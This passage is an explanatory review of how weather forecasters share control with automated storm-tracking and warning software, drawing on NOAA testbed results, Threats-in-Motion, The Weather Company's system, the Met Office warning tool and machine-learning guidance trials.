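*Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (2025), a later NOAA document, concludes from the testbed that probabilistic hazard information can support forecasters' warning decisions. The 2017 results are consistent with that, but they do not isolate the benefit of two-way control. To isolate it, researchers could have given each forecaster two comparable archived events, one with the release function and one without, varying the order and keeping the rest of the tool the same. They could then have used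 the existing logs to measure how often forecasters took over a faulty outline, how long they kept it, and whether the first forecast after they released it still covered the storm.

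## Shared control in forecasting services, 2015 to 2026

Researchers built the 2014–2017 web-based prototype to try out ideas, not to run in a forecast office. Before working forecasters could use two-way control, developers had to build it into Hazard Services, the software gradually replacing the National Weather Service's separate tools for issuing watches and warnings. They had done this in an experimental version by 2018. But much of the later testing was of a simpler form of automation, in which a warning moves with its storm.

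### Two-way control in Hazard Services

Stumpf and Hansen (2018), in *Hazard Services-Probabilistic Hazard Information (HS-PHI)*, describe tests with 18 forecasters over the springs of 2016 to 2018. By the end, forecasters could draw storm objects themselves or take over all or part of an automated one. They could also return control to the software one attribute at a time. Each object had an owner and a lock, as a first step towards letting several forecasters share a map.

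Ownership becomes harder to settle when a storm crosses from one office's area into another's. If the storm is 25 km from the boundary and moving at 50 km/h, the two offices have half an hour to agree on who will take it over and whether to keep the first forecaster's motion and probability. Stumpf and Hansen expected this kind of hand-over to need significant study of how offices work, both internally and with each other. *2019 Experiment Summary* (Berry, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that after a fourth test, the developers planned "permission keys", so that no office could create an object in a neighbour's area without that neighbour's consent. The offices would still have to agree on whose motion and probability to keep.

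Six forecasters took part in the 2019 test. The table shows the average ratings for the Hazard Services version in each year, including the two years when researchers tested it alongside the prototype.

| Year | Workload (0 to 100) | Overall usability (1 to 7, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49.9 | 4.62 |
| 2017 | 58.2 | 5.39 |
| 2018 | 47.7 | 4.95 |
| 2019 | 54.4 | 4.92 |

The ratings did not improve steadily. Forecasters found the software most usable in 2017, the year they also reported the heaviest workload. The rise in workload from 2018 to 2019 may be due to chance. The 2019 ratings had a standard deviation of 18.8, so an average of six independent ratings would have a standard error of almost 8 points, more than the increase itself.

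Forecasters in 2019 said that their confidence fell when automated guidance lagged behind the storm. Such a lag is a good reason to take over an object, but Berry and colleagues do not report how many times forecasters took over objects or released them. Two-way control was therefore added to the Weather Service's own software with little evidence of how forecasters used it there.

### Warnings that move with the storm

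The 2019 software also included Threats-in-Motion (TIM), which applies to ordinary yes-or-no warnings. Under the policy TIM would change, a forecaster can shrink a warning but cannot extend its area or expiry time. Berry, Lyza and colleagues (2024) describe two versions of TIM in *2022–2023 Experiment Summary*. With "Tiny TIM", the forecaster can extend the warning at each update. With "Taller TIM", the software also moves the warning forward every minute between updates.

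In the earlier example of a fixed polygon, a village 40 km ahead of a storm moving at 50 km/h gets only eight minutes' notice because it lies just outside the area covered by the 45-minute warning issued at 4:10 p.m. If the forecaster extends that warning at 4:20, the village gets 38 minutes. If the software moves the warning forward every minute, the village enters the warned area at 4:13 and gets the full 45.

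In the minute-by-minute version, the forecaster outlines the storm, enters its motion and decides whether to turn on the "Persist" setting. While Persist is on, the software moves the front and rear of the warning forward and keeps postponing the warning's expiry. When Persist is off, the front stays in place, but the software still removes the area behind the storm from the warning every minute.

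This automation differs from the ProbSevere outlines because it extrapolates the forecaster's last entry instead of locating the storm in new radar data. If the storm slows from 50 to 40 km/h, the warning will be 2.5 km too far forward after 15 minutes. Its rear edge will also be too far forward, so people under the back of the storm could receive an all-clear while hail is still falling on them.

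Forgetting a warning is also riskier with Persist. An ordinary warning expires, usually within 45 minutes, but a persisted one keeps moving until the forecaster switches off the setting or cancels the warning, even if the storm has dissipated.

Corrections can also cause problems. If a forecaster lowers a storm's speed from 60 to 50 km/h, a 45-minute warning shrinks from 45 km to 37.5 km. People in the last 7.5 km drop out of the warning and return to it within nine minutes. Developers call this the accordion effect. Changing the storm's direction causes a similar "windshield wiper" effect at the sides of the warning. A 10-degree turn shifts the far end of a 40 km warning by about 7 km.

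To prevent this, the developers added a rule that keeps the far end in the warning for a set time, 15 minutes by default, after a forecaster lowers the speed. The software thus delays part of the forecaster's correction, which does little harm in this example because the same places would soon be back in the warning. But the problem remains. According to *Emergency Manager Preferences for Rapidly Updating Severe Weather Warnings* (2025), testbed research found that uncertain storm motion and gaps between forecasters' interventions could limit the value of TIM.

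The ten forecasters who tested Tiny TIM in 2022 and 2023 liked being able to extend warnings. They said it reduced their workload because they no longer had to issue a new warning whenever a storm left the old one. This is plausible, but for most of the 2022 test, the software was so slow that researchers allowed only two warnings at a time. The forecasters' comments from that year are therefore little evidence of how the tool would affect workload in a large outbreak.

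The 2022 group also objected to a proposal to allow extensions only for storms with the higher damage ratings. One of their test cases was the tornado of 3 March 2019 in Lee County, Alabama. The first report came a minute after the tornado hit Beauregard, where 19 people died, so a forecaster who waited for confirmation before extending the warning would have been too late.

### Lost edits and unwanted locks

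The 2016 prototype could discard a forecaster's changes to an outline. Tiny TIM had a similar problem in 2022. When a forecaster edited a warning polygon by hand and then pressed the button that moved it along the storm's track, the software replaced the edited shape with a standard one. Forecasters were also unsure when to press the button.

In the 2023 version, editing the polygon immediately turned on a setting, and the software then moved the edited shape forward. Forecasters had also disliked polygons that advanced automatically with every new radar image, so the developers made that optional.

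NOAA tested Tiny TIM in September 2022 on a system like those in forecast offices, and another fault appeared. If a new radar image arrived while a forecaster was looking at a warning, the software put the warning into editing mode and locked out everyone else. The developers first tried a two-minute grace period, but this did not work well. They then made warnings enter editing mode only when a forecaster changed something.

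The lock is a small example of a transfer of control that nobody requested. The forecaster who opened the warning might not know that they now controlled it, and a colleague who needed to extend the warning could not do so. Tying control to a deliberate change removes both problems.

### Alerts when forecaster and software disagree

Researchers also continued to test the probabilistic prototype. Calhoun, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Hazard Information and Threats-in-Motion*, describe a 2023 test of whether forecasters could maintain probabilities and moving warnings at the same time. The tool now alerted them in four situations:

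- the software's probability for a storm was rising quickly;
- the forecaster's probability and the software's had moved apart;
- the software had stopped tracking a storm;
- the forecaster had not touched a storm for some time, 20 minutes by default.

The second alert guards against forgotten overrides. Suppose a forecaster sets a storm's probability at 40% and turns to another storm. If the software's own estimate for the first storm reaches 80% ten minutes later, an icon appears on that storm. The forecaster can click on it, read the details, and either update the forecast or acknowledge the alert and keep the 40%. The software never resumes control of the probability, so a forecaster who has good reason to disagree with its estimate can continue to do so.

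Forecasters welcomed the alerts but missed many that appeared as banners, which vanished after ten seconds. Most preferred the icons, which stayed on the storm until the forecaster responded. This evidence comes from forecasters' comments, and a stronger test would compare how long outdated probabilities stayed on the map with and without the alerts.

The researchers also made the automated objects steadier by averaging each outline over time and filtering out brief changes in motion. As a result, the software will take longer to follow a real turn, which looks like a brief change at first. Even so, forecasters who had used earlier versions found the automation much easier to work with. In more than 80% of forecasts, participants started from an automated object and made small changes to it.

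Berry and colleagues interpret this as trust, and add that automated probabilities gave forecasters a common starting point on the same storms. Consistency between forecasters is useful to emergency managers, but it doesn't make the forecasts accurate. If the software starts every forecaster at 80% when 50% would be right, they may all agree on a number that is too high.

Returning forecasters reported a lower workload in 2023 than the year before, and one described "a night-and-day difference". But newcomers in 2023 gave workload scores similar to those of first-time participants in 2022. If steadier automation had been the main cause, newcomers should have benefited too. Berry and colleagues therefore think familiarity with the tool mattered most, and note that people who enjoyed the first test were probably more likely to come back.

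Forecasters relied on automation selectively. In 2022, those responsible for several hazards dealt with tornadoes first, then other severe weather, and were mostly comfortable leaving lightning to the software. In 2023, forecasters could keep a warning fixed, let the software clear only the area behind the storm, or let it move the whole warning. They tended to start the week with the first two options and let the software move the whole warning as they gained experience, particularly for storms they expected to last more than an hour.

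The researchers' next planned step was to try a fully automated version of the probabilistic forecasts in local offices. These trials would show how the guidance performs across more places and storms than a testbed can cover, but they would not test two-way control.

### Status in 2026

The Weather Service has introduced Hazard Services in stages. The functions for winter weather and non-precipitation hazards went live in every forecast office on 1 October 2024, according to NOAA Global Systems Laboratory's *Winter and non-precip weather hazard functions go live* (2024). The severe-storm part, which Tiny TIM depends on, was not yet operational during the 2023 tests.

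In January 2024, *Advancing Warnings* (Bates, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reported that the agency's strategic plan supported TIM itself. That June, *Update on Threats-In-Motion for Severe Storm Warnings* (Stumpf, Manross and colleagues, 2024) still described adoption as depending on formal approval. If TIM was approved, Tiny TIM would go into service first and the minute-by-minute version later. The 2025 article on emergency managers still describes TIM as something that "would allow" forecasters to extend warnings. It is unclear whether the Weather Service has approved, delayed or dropped either version since then.

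Tiny TIM marks an extended warning with codes from the Valid Time Event Code (VTEC), which lets other companies' software process warnings automatically. The National Weather Service's *Transition to Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)* (2026) invited comments until 21 September on making CAP the primary format and possibly discontinuing VTEC. If the agency discontinues VTEC, developers will need another way to signal to phones and television stations that an existing warning has grown. The notice is a consultation and doesn't amount to a decision on TIM.

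### Forecasting without a hand-back

The Weather Company, a private forecasting business, and the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, divide the work differently. The table compares their arrangements with the two American designs.

| System | What the forecaster can change | How long the change lasts | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm objects in Hazard Services | Any attribute | Until the forecaster releases it or the object ends | One attribute at a time |
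| Minute-by-minute TIM | The storm's outline and motion, and whether the warning moves | Until the next update | The forecaster keeps control and must end the warning |
| The Weather Company | Limits on the numbers, wording, local notes, model weights | Through new model runs, while the instruction is in force | The automated forecast applies wherever no instruction does |
| Met Office first-guess tool | The whole warning | Until a forecaster changes the warning | The tool only makes suggestions, so it has no control to regain |

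The Weather Company's forecasters used to edit the automated forecast before publication, which delayed it by at least two hours. *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, by Rose, Eck and colleagues, describes the system that replaced this process in July 2014. The company had considered full automation, but its meteorologists argued that people still improved forecasts for about the next 60 hours, especially for precipitation and unusual weather. Under the compromise, the company publishes the automated forecast without waiting for forecasters.

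Forecasters influence the system by drawing an area on a map and attaching an instruction. A "filter" constrains the numbers, a "qualifier" adds wording such as "scattered frost", and a "blurb" adds a note about local conditions. Forecasters can also change how much weight the system gives to different precipitation forecasts. The system applies filters, qualifiers and blurbs only when someone requests a forecast, so these instructions don't delay new data.

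Suppose a forecaster limits a town's snowfall forecast to 6 cm. If three successive model runs predict 2, 9 and 4 cm, the public sees 2, 6 and 4. The forecaster controls only the limit, and the models still set the forecast whenever they stay within it. This avoids the burden of one-way control in the 2016 prototype. But if the storm strengthens and the models correctly predict 15 cm, the old limit holds the forecast at 6 cm until somebody notices.

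The company's forecasters had trouble noticing such things. In a company survey in June 2015, one wrote of "flying blind" because the display did not show cloud cover and temperature. Others complained that maps took from 20 minutes to more than an hour to show new data or their own changes. They could check individual places quickly, but searching a continent for bad forecasts this way was slow. Some said that managers discouraged corrections that improved local forecasts but made the maps look worse.

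The same survey contains good evidence that the system saved time. One forecaster estimated that preparing the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country had taken up to two hours before and now took about 30 minutes. Another found it hard to accept that their earlier edits had not improved the forecast as much as they had believed.

Temperature and precipitation forecasts improved after the change, but Rose and colleagues credit much of the improvement to a new forecasting model introduced at about the same time. None of this evidence is independent. The Weather Company was still promoting the approach in 2026 on a marketing page, *The human intelligence behind the forecast*, where it reported a staff of more than 100 meteorologists but did not compare forecasts made with and without their instructions.

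### First-guess warnings at the Met Office

Met Office forecasters decide on each warning themselves, using a tool that suggests a colour from green to red. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the tool starts from a set of forecasts, such as 51 runs of a weather model with slightly different starting conditions. It counts how many runs predict each level of impact, looks up the colour for each combination of likelihood and impact, and suggests the most serious of these colours.

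For example, if 11 of the 51 runs predict high-impact rain, the share is 21.6%. The tool classes 20% to 40% as a low likelihood, and a low likelihood of high impact gives an amber warning. With 10 runs, the share is 19.6%, which the tool classes as very low. A single run can therefore change the suggestion, so it helps forecasters to know when a case is this close to the boundary.

Economou and colleagues criticize the rule because it treats the share of runs as the real probability and never weighs the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a missed event. They propose choosing the warning with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest case, with only one kind of warning and a probability *p* of severe weather, the expected losses are:

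Loss from warning = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Loss from not warning = *p* × cost of a miss

If a miss is five times as bad for a householder as a false alarm, the householder should want a warning whenever the forecast probability is above 1/6, or about 17%. A forecaster who worries about losing credibility might regard a miss as only twice as bad, and would wait until the probability passed 1/3. At 25%, the householder would want a warning and the forecaster would not issue one, even though both accept the forecast. Whoever sets the relative weight of misses and false alarms therefore controls part of the warning decision before a forecaster sees the suggestion.

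Economou and colleagues compared the two methods using rainfall in Devon over two winters. The Met Office rule produced fewer high-level warnings than their own system did for a typical member of the public, so it may suit cautious users badly. The comparison covers only one county and leaves out the forecasters, who are free to ignore the rule. Some of the team worked at the Met Office, so the critique is not fully independent. The tool may also have changed since 2016.

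Forecasters also use information that the tool lacks. Roberts, a Met Office researcher and former operational forecaster, has been interviewing and observing colleagues as they decide on warnings (*Data to Decisions*, 2025). These forecasters consider school holidays, large outdoor events and road closures, and lower their thresholds in summer because trees in leaf cause more disruption. Much of this information is hard to measure, and some of it is not in digital form.

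This gives forecasters good reasons to depart from a first guess, but it also makes their decisions hard to standardize. One forecaster told Roberts that relying on an "innate inbuilt sense" was an unsatisfactory way to issue warnings. Roberts does not report how often such judgment improves a warning.

### Machine-learning guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System

NOAA's experimental Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) simulates storms up to six hours ahead and issues a new set of 18 forecasts every half hour. Machine-learning models then estimate the chance that each predicted storm will produce a tornado, large hail or severe wind. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, tested whether these estimates helped people who already had the simulations.

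The trial ran on weekdays from 2 May to 3 June 2022, using live weather. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both groups drew maps of the chance of severe weather in each of two coming hours. One group had only the simulations, while the other also had the machine-learning estimates. Participants switched groups during the week.

The group with the estimates produced better forecasts for all three hazards on several measures. But its members were not significantly more confident, and they reported looking at more products than the other group. They seem to have treated the estimates as one more thing to check. Flora and colleagues had expected forecasters to gain confidence and need fewer products.

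Participants could also click on a storm for an explanation of the estimate, which showed five of the variables behind it and how their values compared with those of earlier severe storms. The five were the same for every storm with a given hazard, so if a probability had risen because of any other variable, the display would not have shown the reason. Participants said the explanations helped them understand the model but added to their work.

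The trial provides limited evidence about working forecasters. Only two of the six to eight members in each group were Weather Service forecasters. Both groups used the same website, and the researchers relied on an honour system to keep one group from looking at the estimates. The comparison also measures only what the software added to people's forecasts, so it does not show how much human judgement added to the software's output.

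The trial provides evidence about relying on guidance but very little about overriding it or resuming control, because participants drew the maps themselves and the software never maintained one. *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025* (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary findings from another NOAA spring experiment, held in 2025. It is still unclear how well forecasters would take over from the newest AI guidance in the middle of an event.

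### The dispute over the forecaster's future role

*The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) argues for keeping people closely involved. The article is based on a series of webinars and panel discussions in 2019 and 2020. It argues that people and computers are interdependent, citing the 2018 paper by Karstens and colleagues and a 2017 book by Robert Hoffman, who is also a co-author of the article.

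They mainly argue that no automated system is entirely self-sufficient, and that people have to recognize when the computer's picture of the atmosphere no longer matches reality and correct it. They also reject the idea that automation reduces the need for staff, because someone has to create, operate and repair the technology. They expect people to remain essential in explaining forecasts and helping others make decisions.

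The case for automating routine forecasts rests on accuracy and speed. Stuart and colleagues acknowledge studies in which automated forecasts may have surpassed human skill, and ask whether editing such forecasts is still forecasting. They expect that as models improve, forecasters will control the forecast only for high-impact events. At The Weather Company, forecasters stopped making most of their routine edits and saved a lot of time. One of them praised the system for covering a wide area with "minimal man-power", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that automation doesn't reduce the need for staff.

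Both positions leave most ordinary weather to the computer, so they are closer than they first appear. The argument that automation always needs people is weaker than Stuart and colleagues suggest, because it shows only that someone must maintain the system, and that person could be a programmer who works office hours. Stuart and colleagues themselves describe a possible future, some decades away, in which people mainly develop algorithms, check results and deal with users. Their consensus that forecasters will stay more involved than that is the judgment of 19 people, most of them meteorologists, and not the result of a test.

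Severe storms make it harder to decide whether to leave routine forecasts to automation. A tornado warning, unlike a temperature forecast for next Tuesday, cannot wait for a specialist to investigate an odd result. A forecaster who must step in within minutes has to be on shift, watching the storm and in practice. Automating routine forecasts removes some of the work that has traditionally kept forecasters in practice, as Snellman warned in 1977. An office that automates them would have to replace the lost experience, for example with regular drills on archived storms in which the automation fails without notice.
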